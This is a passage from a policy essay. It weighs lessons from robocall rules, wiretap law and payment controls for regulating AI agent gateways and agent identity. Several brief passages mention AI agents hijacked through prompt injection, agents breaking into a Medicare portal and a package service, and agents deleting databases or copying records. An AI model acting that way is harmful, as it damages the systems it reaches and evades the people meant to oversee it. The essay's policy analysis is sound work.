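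Some carriers also sign calls they shouldn't. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls displayed the number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them on the network, had signed them at level A, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). A recipient's carrier that relied on the signature would have trusted these calls more than an unsigned call from a real clinic.

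Lingo was not an isolated case. The credit-reporting company TransUnion told the FCC that the ten carriers TransNexus ranked as the largest sources of robocalls had signed 89.4% of their calls at level A. A bad carrier sets the level itself and earns money on each call, so it has a strong incentive to choose the highest one. The FCC concluded in 2022 that the system was effective as designed but that its benefits depended on carriers applying the standards properly. This is a weak defence, because the rule is meant to restrain carriers that have an incentive to misapply it.

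The way the FCC measures success partly explains the favourable verdict. The TRACED Act requires periodic reviews of the technology's efficacy, and INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations, point out that the FCC has judged efficacy by how well the system authenticates caller ID. A fraudulent call therefore counts as a success if it is correctly signed.

Complaints to the FCC give a rough idea of the effect on the public:

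| Complaints about | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive caller ID | 53,763 | 57,075 | 39,744 | 31,594 | 29,180 |
| Recorded or artificial voices and junk faxes | 38,657 | 46,189 | 39,436 | 31,042 | 33,137 |
| Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | 92,043 | 97,677 | 70,753 | 57,917 | 73,028 |

Between 2021 and 2024, complaints about deceptive caller ID fell by 49%, while complaints about recorded voices fell by 28% and those about sales calls by 25%. This is roughly what we would expect if signatures made spoofing harder but did little to stop the calls themselves. But the FCC introduced several other measures in the same years, one complaint can count in more than one category, and people may have stopped complaining.

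Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls a month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*, published in November 2026. The most recent monthly figures, in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, show that the rate of signed robocalls is mostly level.

Signatures have been more useful for finding out who sent a call, because each one identifies the carrier that signed it. They also help show how concentrated illegal calling is among carriers. ZipDX, a telephone company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. Removing those 25 and keeping them out would achieve more than persuading every honest carrier to sign.

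### Tracing calls and controlling who may send them

Many illegal robocalls come from abroad, where the FCC has little power, so it regulates the US firms that bring them into the country. In telephone law, a gateway provider is a US carrier that receives calls directly from a foreign carrier and passes them to another US carrier. The term is unrelated to agent gateways. Since 2022 the FCC has extended the signing duty to these firms and required them to file a plan for limiting illegal calls.

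The plans go into the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list that opened in April 2021. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that every carrier must now file an entry that names its owners and describes its role in carrying calls, its use of STIR/SHAKEN and its precautions against illegal traffic. A carrier may accept calls directly only from firms in the database. Since April 2023 this rule has also covered foreign carriers that send calls displaying US numbers, although those carriers don't have to sign the calls. Removing a firm from the database therefore disconnects it from the American network without anyone having to seize its equipment or find its owners.

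The FCC relies on the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of carriers, to find where a suspicious call began. The group asks the recipient's carrier which firm handed over the call, then asks that firm the same question, and continues until it reaches the origin or a dead end. Investigators originally needed a separate subpoena for every carrier in the chain, but carriers now have to answer within 24 hours.

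The group began 3,606 traces of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024. In 69% of the traces completed that year, the originating carrier warned or cut off the caller, down from 84% in 2023. The group also came across 275 carriers it hadn't encountered before, up from 270 in 2023. An internet phone company can start up with rented servers and almost no staff, so new ones can easily replace any that are removed.

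Fines have not deterred these firms. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million, but neither the agency nor the Justice Department collected any money for robocall violations in 2024. Under Kraakman's theory, using a gatekeeper is justified when fines fail to deter violators.

### How fast removal works, and whether firms return

The final step is quick. On 25 August 2025, the FCC (2025) removed more than 1,200 firms from the database, and other carriers had two business days to stop taking their calls, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs*. These firms and 185 others that the FCC had removed on 6 August made up about 13.7% of all entries.

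Reaching that step took much longer. The FCC had ordered 2,411 firms to correct or justify their entries more than eight months earlier, on 10 December 2024. Its procedure for blocking a carrier over particular illegal calls is also slow. The FCC first sends a notice, then an initial order that gives the carrier a last chance to comply, and then a final order that gives other carriers 30 days to block it. When Veriwave Telco ignored a notice of 4 April 2024 about tax-relief robocalls, the FCC took until 8 July to issue the initial order. With the 30 days for blocking added, even a firm that never replied could have kept its connection for at least four months.

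The delay exists because disconnecting a carrier also cuts off its honest customers. But a robocaller can place an enormous number of calls in four months, and an agent could do a great deal of damage in that time. A government that wanted to exclude dangerous agents quickly would need a separate emergency procedure.

The August removals also depended more on paperwork than on proof of fraud. The FCC (2025) said that the 185 firms had kept deficient entries after repeated warnings and had apparently either taken part in illegal campaigns or failed to help investigators. The larger removal was formally for failing to keep an accurate entry. An inaccurate entry is much easier to prove than knowledge of a customer's fraud, so the FCC could remove so many firms at once. But a firm can correct its entry without changing which customers it serves.

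STI-GA reports that some carriers refiled soon after removal and worked with the FCC to make their new entries compliant, and that others had a second entry under the name of an affiliate or owner. The FCC suspects that bad actors also file "dummy" entries for companies that do not operate, to use when the FCC removes the original. Nobody has published the share of removed firms that came back, so it is hard to estimate how much removal deters bad actors.

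Removal from the database and loss of the right to sign calls were also largely separate penalties. STI-GA checked the 2,000 or more firms in the December 2024 order and found only 52 that might hold signing tokens. By the end of 2025, seven had faced revocation after the FCC deleted their entries. In the same year, 99 carriers lost their tokens for not paying their fees. STI-GA moved cautiously to avoid revoking tokens by mistake, but the difference suggests that a rule is much easier to enforce when it has a clear trigger.

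The FCC also found that carriers claimed at least partial use of STIR/SHAKEN in 6,689 entries, although only 2,143 carriers were authorised to sign. Some affiliates may have been sharing tokens, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many entries were wrong. The FCC could have found this discrepancy at any time by comparing two public lists.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed to treat an entry as valid only after accepting it for publication, and asked whether new firms should provide a letter of credit from a bank. A bank guarantee would make it expensive to start again under another name, and would give the FCC some money to collect. Meanwhile, removals continue on a smaller scale. Sandberg (2026), in *FCC CRACKDOWN ON ILLEGAL ROBOCALLERS!*, reports 14 on 2 September 2026. The FCC has also started to restrict the supply of numbers. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese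 telecom firms from direct access to US numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

### Making carriers check on one another

Carriers don't always drop a bad carrier, even when they have good information about it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC about SK Teleco, a carrier that sent scam calls. The carriers next in the chain had learned of its role from repeated traces but kept accepting its traffic. FCC rules already required them to take "reasonable and effective steps" against such suppliers, but let them choose the steps.

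In May 2026 the FCC proposed to replace this discretion with a list of requirements. Before doing business with another carrier, a carrier would have to collect details of the other's ownership and finances, check its compliance record, verify the information it provided and monitor its traffic. It would have to refuse or end service if the other carrier was, or was likely to be, a source of illegal calls. The FCC argues for starting with carriers mainly because there are far fewer of them than telephone connections. The United States has about 471 million retail connections but fewer than 11,000 carriers in the database, and each carrier deals directly with only a small share of the others.

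The same reasoning supports regulating platform providers over individual deployers, at least for duties that a provider can perform without knowing much about each agent. But the history of the rule also shows the risk of vague standards. Under a requirement to take "reasonable steps", a firm must decide how far to investigate its own paying customers, and the least scrupulous firms will do very little.

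### Registering the people who buy SIM cards

Many countries go further and require mobile users to show identification before activating a SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to a network. Governments often justify this as a measure against crime, but there is little evidence that it works. In *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards*, a review of national policies, GSMA (2016) found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. The review does not estimate the effect statistically, and GSMA is the trade association of mobile operators, which bear much of the cost of registration.

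The best-known case is Mexico, which introduced registration in 2009 and abandoned it about three years later, after an assessment concluded that it had not helped prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The assessment compared one country before and after the rule, while violence linked to the drug trade was rising for other reasons, so it cannot show what would have happened without registration. A stronger study would compare regions or countries that adopted the rule at different times and count crimes committed by phone separately from other crimes.

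There is still good reason to expect registration to have a limited effect, because a criminal can buy a SIM card registered in someone else's name or use a foreign one, and the record then leads police to the wrong person. Registration may still help solve crimes by careless offenders. It would be sensible to expect the same from any rule for agents that relies only on a deployer's name.

### Built-in access for wiretaps

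The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to design their networks to allow court-ordered interception. Officials had worried that digital switching would make wiretaps impossible. Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for changes to equipment already in use. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The law achieved its direct aim, and police still rely on it.

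The systems that make interception possible are also valuable to spies. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed the main points the next month in a joint statement quoted by TechTarget. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests".

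In December 2024 a senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had reached CALEA systems, but said they had not always entered the networks through them. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the interception equipment. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) also reports that many of the breached systems lacked adequate logs of activity on their devices.

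Much about the campaign is still uncertain. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that officials declined to say how many carriers or people it had affected. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) later put the count at no fewer than nine American carriers and dozens elsewhere. The FBI official would not specify which national-security surveillance systems the hackers had reached. In December 2024, officials could not say that the carriers had expelled the hackers. CISA (2025) and its partners issued a further warning that August about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who kept long-term access to networks, and said the activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon.

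CALEA made a successful break-in more harmful by adding to what hackers could steal, though it may not have made a break-in more likely. The law led carriers to keep information about court-ordered surveillance in systems of a predictable kind, and a foreign government can learn from that information which of its agents are under suspicion. But it would be wrong to conclude that CALEA caused the breach. The hackers had several aims, and carriers would hold call records for billing even without the law.

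A law that gave officials standing access to agents' logs, or a remote way to halt them, would create a similar target. The Hugging Face agents' takeover of OpenAI's package service shows that agents, as well as foreign spies, could break in. After Salt Typhoon, the agencies advised carriers to manage devices over a separate network and to log blocked traffic. The law should require such precautions from the start, because a carrier that has built an access system to comply has little commercial reason to spend more on protecting it.

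### Which conditions carry over to agents

One feature that telephone regulation depends on and agents lack is a common numbering plan. American carriers draw numbers from a shared pool, so a carrier can check whether a number is assigned to its customer. Google and Microsoft each give agents identities in their own systems, and a bank that receives requests from both companies' agents has no common list to consult. Something would have to fill this gap before a signature on an agent's request could mean as much as even level A does on a call.

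Universal interconnection is harder to replace. A carrier needs other carriers to complete its calls, so removing it from a database can disconnect it within two business days. An agent can reach a bank's website over the open internet without any gateway operator's permission. A list of approved agent platforms would exclude nobody unless the services that agents contact refused everyone else, and there are far more of these services than telephone carriers. Banks and large shops might manage this, but a small website would lose visitors by turning away unfamiliar software.

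Licensing makes only a limited difference. Traditional carriers hold FCC authorisations, but many internet phone companies do not, and the Robocall Mitigation Database became a light substitute for a licence. The largest platform providers are established firms with offices, assets and reputations, so a regulator could examine each of them thoroughly and would rarely have to worry about a company reappearing under another name. This advantage over telephone regulation would shrink if the law covered every service that controls agents' access to the outside world. Thousands of companies might then have to register, and the regulator would have the same trouble with false and outdated entries that the FCC has.

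Traceback needs the least adaptation for AI agents. A website that was attacked could ask the network or cloud host that delivered the requests where they came from, and each firm along the route would have a fixed time to name the customer or service it received them from. This wouldn't require a shared numbering plan or a permanent government connection to anyone's systems. A trace would fail if a firm had kept no records or was outside the law's reach, but it would still identify the firm that could not or would not answer. A regulator could then warn other firms about it or order them to stop accepting its traffic.

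## What payment regulation shows about duties placed on banks and card networks

A card payment resembles a tool call more closely than a telephone call does. In both, one party asks another to do something, and a firm in between can refuse. Trademark owners, legislators and campaigners have used this ability to refuse payments to act against sellers they couldn't reach directly, with very uneven results.

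When a customer buys from an online shop, the shop sends the card number and the price to its own bank, called the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank asks the customer's bank, called the issuing bank, for approval through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The request includes a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the shop's line of business, such as 5912 for pharmacies. The money usually moves about a day later. If the shop vanishes and customers dispute their payments, the acquiring bank must cover the loss.

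### How researchers found the banks behind spam

Most spammers in 2010 worked on commission, typically earning 30–50% of each sale they brought in. An affiliate programme ran the online shop, took the payments and arranged delivery. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find out which part of this business would be hardest to replace.

Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites automatically, and picked out those selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. They then bought products from these sites, and for 76 purchases their card issuer helped them identify the bank that received the payment.

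Only 13 banks handled the test purchases, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam in the study. That figure measures advertising rather than sales, and it is based on the assumption that each programme used the same bank for all its sites. The test purchases supported that assumption with only two exceptions.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domain names. But a spammer could replace a domain for less than a dollar and rent a server for about $30 a month, while a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange and few banks would knowingly accept such a customer. The researchers kept buying for another four months and found that nearly all the programmes that had changed banks had stayed within the same small group. A chokepoint therefore has to have few suppliers and be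 slow or expensive to replace, and a server without a gateway doesn't meet the second condition.

### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, for about two years. The researchers attempted 676 orders and completed 429, through 30 banks. During the study, trademark owners began a campaign of complaints to the card networks, so the researchers could compare accounts that drew complaints with accounts that did not.

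A trademark owner complained by buying something from the shop and sending the evidence to the card network. The network traced the acquiring bank and told it to act or face fines. The researchers had data on roughly 170 complaints, and in all but a few the account disappeared within 30 days.

The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

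| Next purchase | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but the last row shows weaker evidence that they stopped programmes from taking payments. For medicines, programmes were slightly less likely to stop taking payments after a complaint (13% against 18%). For software, they were about twice as likely to stop (38% against 18%), though this is based on only 16 accounts. Some orders may also have failed because sellers had learned to recognise the researchers.

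Statements from the software sellers are better evidence of success. One large software maker had pursued every programme, and then every new account the programmes opened. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programmes had closed. Medicine sellers, a larger and richer group, faced less thorough complaints and mostly survived. McCoy and colleagues conclude that closing accounts sporadically raises a seller's costs, but that driving sellers out takes persistence.

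Banks that accepted risky merchants commonly held back 10% of the merchants' revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a merchant that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

Some sellers adapted by telephoning new customers or demanding a scan of their identity documents to keep out investigators. This also kept out customers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Two programmes that sold software removed the complaining company's products but kept selling other companies' products, because only a trademark's owner could complain about its use. Other sellers routed payments through unrelated businesses, including a car rental agency in Spain.

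The most common response was to lie about the category code. In 2010 close to 90% of the medicine purchases had the correct code. Visa then classified pharmacy codes as high-risk and tightened the rules for banks that served such merchants. By mid-2012 about 70% of recent purchases had a false code, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics. A gateway rule that relied on deployers to describe their agents' purposes would encourage them to give false descriptions too.

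Payment pressure has also worked against criminal services that flood a website with traffic for a fee. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that action against their payment accounts could limit these services and make it riskier for them to accept payments. But the spam studies did not measure total sales, so we can't tell how many buyers found another shop.

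### The American ban on gambling payments

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks could refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers, and pointed to online gambling as a precedent. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which Congress passed in 2006, forbids gambling businesses to knowingly accept payments for unlawful online bets and requires payment firms to adopt procedures to block those payments.

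Much of the blocking had started before the Act. In 2002 GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, found that many large card issuers were already using transaction codes to refuse gambling payments. Some casinos evaded the restrictions with false codes, but the restrictions still led analysts to lower their revenue forecasts for the industry. Citibank, with about 12% of the American credit card market, had allowed gambling payments until New York's attorney general investigated it. According to Mondaq's *Citibank Promises to Block Online Gambling Credit Card Charges*, the bank then agreed to block them and pay $400,000 to groups that help problem gamblers.

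*Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (Federal Reserve and Treasury, 2008) set out the detailed duties two years after the Act. Only card systems had codes that let a bank recognise a gambling payment while processing it. For cheques, wire transfers and other bank payments, the rule relies mainly on the bank that opens a business's account to check what the business does. It exempts most other banks in the chain because they have no practical way of knowing this. A gateway that cannot parse an agent's web traffic is in a similar position to a bank processing a cheque, and a rule for agents could divide duties in the same way.

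Banks wanted the government to publish a list of unlawful gambling businesses for them to block. About 40 people and organisations commented on the idea, and about 35 supported it. The Federal Reserve and Treasury refused because they would have had to interpret every state's gambling laws, and because businesses could change the names under which they took payments faster than officials could update a list. They also declined to define "unlawful Internet gambling" any further than the Act had, although banks warned that the vagueness would raise their costs. The Federal Reserve and Treasury's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2009) then gave banks more time by postponing the deadline of 1 December 2009.

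The Act changed who offered gambling more than whether Americans could gamble. Gambling and the Law's *A Surge in the War of Intimidation*, which is openly hostile to the Act, reports that publicly traded companies such as PartyGaming turned away American players at once, and that the players moved to privately owned sites. Batt (2021), writing for a gambling trade service, found that offshore gambling continued largely uninterrupted until 15 April 2011, when federal officials shut down several poker sites, and that illegal sites were still thriving a decade later.

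Nobody has isolated the Act's effect from that of the earlier blocking or the later prosecutions, so we can't conclude that it was useless. But the firms that left the market were those with shareholders and reputations to protect. A strict gateway rule could likewise drive out cautious deployers while the others find a different route. In the spam cases, a trademark owner could name a shop and prove the violation with one purchase, whereas under the Act a bank had to work out for itself whether a bet was legal in the gambler's state.

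### The cost and effect of money-laundering rules

Money-laundering law gives banks a much broader duty. They must verify their customers' identities, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated from a survey that fighting financial crime cost $206 billion worldwide in 2023. The company sells compliance software, so it has an interest in the figure, but nobody disputes that the cost is very large.

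Anti-money-laundering rules appear to have little effect. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In 2020 the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times the amount authorities recover.

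These ratios are rough because criminals' income has to be estimated. They also omit the crimes people presumably never attempt because they couldn't bank the proceeds, and the convictions investigators win using bank records without recovering any money. Still, after decades of enforcement, supporters of the rules cannot point to a good estimate showing that the rules reduce crime enough to justify their cost. An official proposing that platform providers report "suspicious" agents should take this record seriously.

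Part of the problem is that reporting costs a bank little, while failing to report can bring a ruinous fine. In 2011 the economist Előd Takáts showed with a theoretical model that very high fines can make reports less useful, because banks report transactions they don't suspect and investigators can no longer pick out the serious ones. A gateway handles far more tool calls than a bank does payments, so a similar duty could within days produce more reports than a regulator could review. A duty to keep records and produce them on request avoids this, since nobody has to decide in advance what is suspicious.

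### Strong customer authentication in the European Union

The European Union had more success with a narrower duty. Its second Payment Services Directive generally requires payment firms to use strong customer authentication, which means confirming a customer's identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. A firm can skip this for some payments, such as small contactless purchases or remote payments it assesses as low-risk, but it is then liable if the payment was unauthorised.

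The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), found that card payments within the European Economic Area (EEA) had twice the fraud rate in 2024 without this check as with it. Card fraud was also about seventeen times more common than in domestic payments when the other party's payment firm was outside the EEA, where the law may not require the check.

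Neither comparison is an experiment. Payments abroad differ from domestic ones in many ways, and fraud outside the EEA was high even among payments with strong authentication. The choice of which payments to exempt can also reverse the result. Bank transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without, probably because banks exempt the safest ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. The card results still fit the rule's purpose, because the most common type of remote card fraud uses stolen card details, and a thief who has only those details can't pass a second authentication factor.

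Fraudsters have moved towards what the rule doesn't cover. Most types of exempt remote card payment had fraud rates above the average for all card payments, which was 0.033% by value. More than half of the money lost to fraudulent transfers in 2024 was sent by customers whom fraudsters had manipulated into paying. ECB (2025) describes the check as still effective against the frauds it was designed for, while new types of fraud are growing. Total payment fraud rose by 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, though it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

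An agent hijacked through prompt injection is much like a manipulated customer. Its credentials are valid and its request is properly signed, but it is acting for the attacker. Identity checks on agents should therefore reduce impersonation but do little to prevent hijacking.

The EU's approach to exemptions is worth copying for agents. A European payment firm that skips the check takes on the risk itself, whereas American telephone law exempted old equipment for years and left the public to bear the consequences. The EU's protection is limited, though, as customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, many of which they had been tricked into approving.

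### Pressure without a legal order

Payment firms have also cut off customers when no law clearly required it. In late 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Senator Joe Lieberman called on companies to stop serving it, and within weeks PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America stopped processing its donations. PayPal cited a State Department letter that described the publication as illegal. No court had found WikiLeaks guilty of anything, and the US Treasury said the following month that it lacked the evidence to impose sanctions on the organisation. WikiLeaks said in 2011 that the cutoff had cost it 95% of its revenue.

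WikiLeaks's most effective recourse was Icelandic contract law. In 2013, more than two years after card networks cut off donations to WikiLeaks, Iceland's Supreme Court upheld an order that Valitor, Visa's partner there, resume service to a company that had collected them.

An American court went further in a case about Backpage, a website for classified advertisements. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, believed the site's adult section promoted prostitution and child trafficking. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. On 29 June 2015 he instead wrote to Visa and Mastercard, asking them to "cease and desist" from letting customers pay for advertisements on such sites. He also mentioned the federal money-laundering statute. Within days both companies had withdrawn from Backpage altogether, although adult advertisements were only one of its eleven categories.

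Posner (2015), writing for a federal appeals court in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*, held that Sheriff Dart had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade others to leave it, but they may not threaten legal penalties to suppress lawful speech, even if they have no power to carry out the threat. The evidence was unusually good, because a memo by Dart's staff had recommended reminding the card companies of their "own potential liability", and a Visa employee had written that the sheriff's messages could easily pass for blackmail.

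The court ordered Dart to stop threatening payment firms and to send them a copy of its order, but it did not order Visa or Mastercard to resume serving Backpage. Federal authorities seized the site in April 2018 as part of a criminal case. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously applied the same principle to a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association.

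Operation Choke Point shows how pressure on banks can affect businesses other than its targets. In 2013 the US Justice Department began subpoenaing banks and payment processors that it suspected of handling money for fraudulent merchants. Some of the cases were sound. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had published a list of "high-risk" businesses that included payday lenders and ammunition sellers alongside obvious frauds, and lawful firms complained that banks were closing their accounts. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. An internal review at the Justice Department found no improper targeting of lawful lenders, and the department declared the operation over in 2017. Payday lenders who had sued the FDIC settled in 2019, so no court decided whether the pressure was unlawful.

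The games removed in 2025 had even less protection, because no official was involved. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment firms to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. In July, Steam, the largest shop for PC games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors or their card networks and banks, and removed many titles. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult works from search, including ones nobody had complained about, while it reviewed them. It later restored the free ones.

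Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that payment processors had passed on the demand and had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. A developer whose game was removed therefore had nobody to appeal to. The First Amendment did not help these developers, because it restrains governments, not private companies.

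Agents could face the same difficulty. Their requests may pass through a model provider, an identity service and a gateway, each run by a different firm. A law that requires any of these firms to refuse traffic should also require the refusing firm to identify itself and state its reason.

### Why firms refuse too many customers

Posner explains that Visa and Mastercard gave in to a county sheriff because Backpage's business was worth far less to them than the possible cost of lawsuits and bad publicity. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was $135 million, while the two card companies together had revenue of more than $22 billion. Assuming they kept 2% of Backpage's revenue, its business was worth $2.7 million a year to them, or about 0.01% of their own revenue.

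The same reasoning applies to any intermediary that pays for the harm it lets through but not for the lawful customers it turns away. Suppose a provider earns $200 a year from each deployer and expects a $100,000 penalty if a deployer turns out to be harmful. It will keep a deployer only if

probability of harm × $100,000 < $200,

so it will refuse anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of causing harm. Among deployers right at that limit, it would turn away 499 lawful ones for each harmful one. These figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. What the 499 lose never enters the provider's calculation.

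Laws sometimes make the imbalance worse. The gambling Act protects a payment firm from lawsuits if it blocks a payment that it reasonably believes to be unlawful, but gives no matching protection to a gambler or merchant whose lawful payment is blocked. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury acknowledged that firms would struggle to stop unlawful bets without burdening lawful payments, which make up the vast majority. Their rule requires procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent unlawful transactions and does not penalise a firm for every one it fails to stop. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities* adds that firms may write procedures to suit their own business. This flexibility probably reduces over-compliance and weakens enforcement.

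A rule for gateways could go further by also discouraging wrongful refusals. It could require providers to pay compensation when they ignore evidence that a deployer is legitimate, or to publish how many refusals they later reverse. Narrow duties that a machine can check would also help, because a provider told to refuse payments above a deployer's registered limit has no reason to refuse smaller ones. A broad duty to refuse "harmful" agents would give the provider a strong reason to drop a security researcher whose agent looks like a hacker's. When the government orders a refusal, the order needs a clear legal basis and a route of appeal.

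### How card networks identify shopping agents

Visa and Mastercard have started to build agents into their systems. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to Visa, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a private key, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. The signature applies to one site and expires quickly, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere. Because the signature is sent with an ordinary web request, it can also identify agents that work through a browser, which cloud gateways have trouble identifying.

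Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, works mainly through the payment. Mastercard registers the agent and replaces the customer's card number with a token tied to that agent and to what the customer has allowed. The issuing bank can then recognise that an agent is making a purchase and decline it without cancelling the customer's card. This control is close to what a regulator would want from a stop mechanism, at least for spending.

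Both descriptions come from the companies that sell the schemes, and there is little evidence of use. In December 2025 Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents. A trial of that size cannot show how well the protocol would withstand determined fraudsters, and it is a poor guide to how much shopping agents do in late 2026. Mastercard planned to make Agent Pay available to all its American cardholders by the end of 2025, but that does not show how many of them use it.

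Participation is also voluntary. An agent that has its user's card number can still type it into a payment form as a person would, and the issuing bank may never know that an agent made the payment. Participation could become harder to avoid if shops refused unsigned agents or if banks made shops liable for fraud by those agents. Card networks can impose such terms by contract on every bank that belongs to them, which no operator of an agent gateway can do.

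### What made payments governable

The contracts explain much of this. Every acquiring bank has agreed to the networks' rules and can be fined or expelled, so a complaint to one network can affect a merchant whose bank is in Azerbaijan or Mauritius. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have no common rulebook for agents and no body that could expel one of them. A statute could fill part of this gap within one country, but it would not bind a provider abroad the way a network contract binds a foreign bank.

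Anyone with a card can also find out which bank serves a suspicious shop by buying something there, because the transaction identifies the bank. A website attacked by an agent has no equivalent test, because the agent's requests don't normally reveal which gateway, if any, they came through. Signed requests would begin to fix this by letting investigators contact a suspicious agent themselves and trace the provider behind it.

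It also helps that a bank can reverse many card payments after the fact and can recover losses from revenue it has withheld from the merchant. By contrast, an agent that deletes a database or copies medical records has done the damage before anyone can object. Regulators could require deposits from deployers of high-risk agents, but a deposit large enough to cover a serious breach would exclude most small companies.

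The biggest difference between card networks and agent gateways is what a business loses by leaving. A shop that loses card payments loses most of its customers, and the spam sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin in 2012 failed to replace card payments. A deployer that leaves a managed gateway can still reach nearly every website, so gateways don't yet control anything it needs.

Agents that spend money are an exception, since they have to pay somehow. Card networks and banks are already a better chokepoint for these agents than any cloud gateway, and they could limit an agent's spending or ban a fraudulent agent. Neither measure would have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, which never needed to buy anything.

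## Requiring agents to be identifiable

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how victims of other harms, like website owners, can be unable to tell whose agent harmed them. In romance scams, for example, each victim sees only an invented persona. An identity rule would require agents to carry credentials that can be traced to someone responsible. Telephone and payment regulators could build on existing phone numbers and bank accounts, but for agents, legislators first have to decide what a credential should identify.

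### What the rule has to bind together

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares identifying agents to using licence plates, which link a car to its driver through a registry. The paper uses the term "identity binding" for authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Here, "agent" means a particular instance, which is one copy of the model and its supporting software, set up for one user with its own history, memory and tools. A company may run thousands of copies of the same refund agent, of which perhaps only one has read a malicious message.

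An investigator would want four facts about an agent:

| Fact | Why it matters | Evidence available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Separates one misbehaving copy from the rest | A short-lived credential for the running program | Shows which program is running, not what it will do |
| Software and model version | Helps find other agents with the same fault | A digital fingerprint of the program's files | Does not cover a model on another company's servers |
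| Deployer | Shows whom to hold liable | An account with a platform provider | Details may be false or out of date |
| User, if there is one | Shows who asked for the action | A token that names both user and agent | Often lost when another firm's agent takes over |

The model version is the hardest to establish. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended uses, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that there is no cryptographic link between a card and the model in use. The paper describes a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model's parameters in the agent's identity, so that any change to the model would invalidate that identity. This could work for a company that runs an open-weight model itself, but a deployer that rents a model over the internet cannot take the fingerprint. The rule would therefore have to require the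 model provider to state which version answered each request.

Chan and colleagues also suggest attaching certificates to an agent, for example to show how much human review it receives. But TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and Edelman found in 2009 that the sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it had not. An identity rule would work better if it required only facts that somebody can verify.

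### How an agent proves who it is

Suppose Maya, an office manager, asks her firm's AI purchasing agent to order a desk for no more than $450. The agent will need several kinds of credential, each covering something the others don't.

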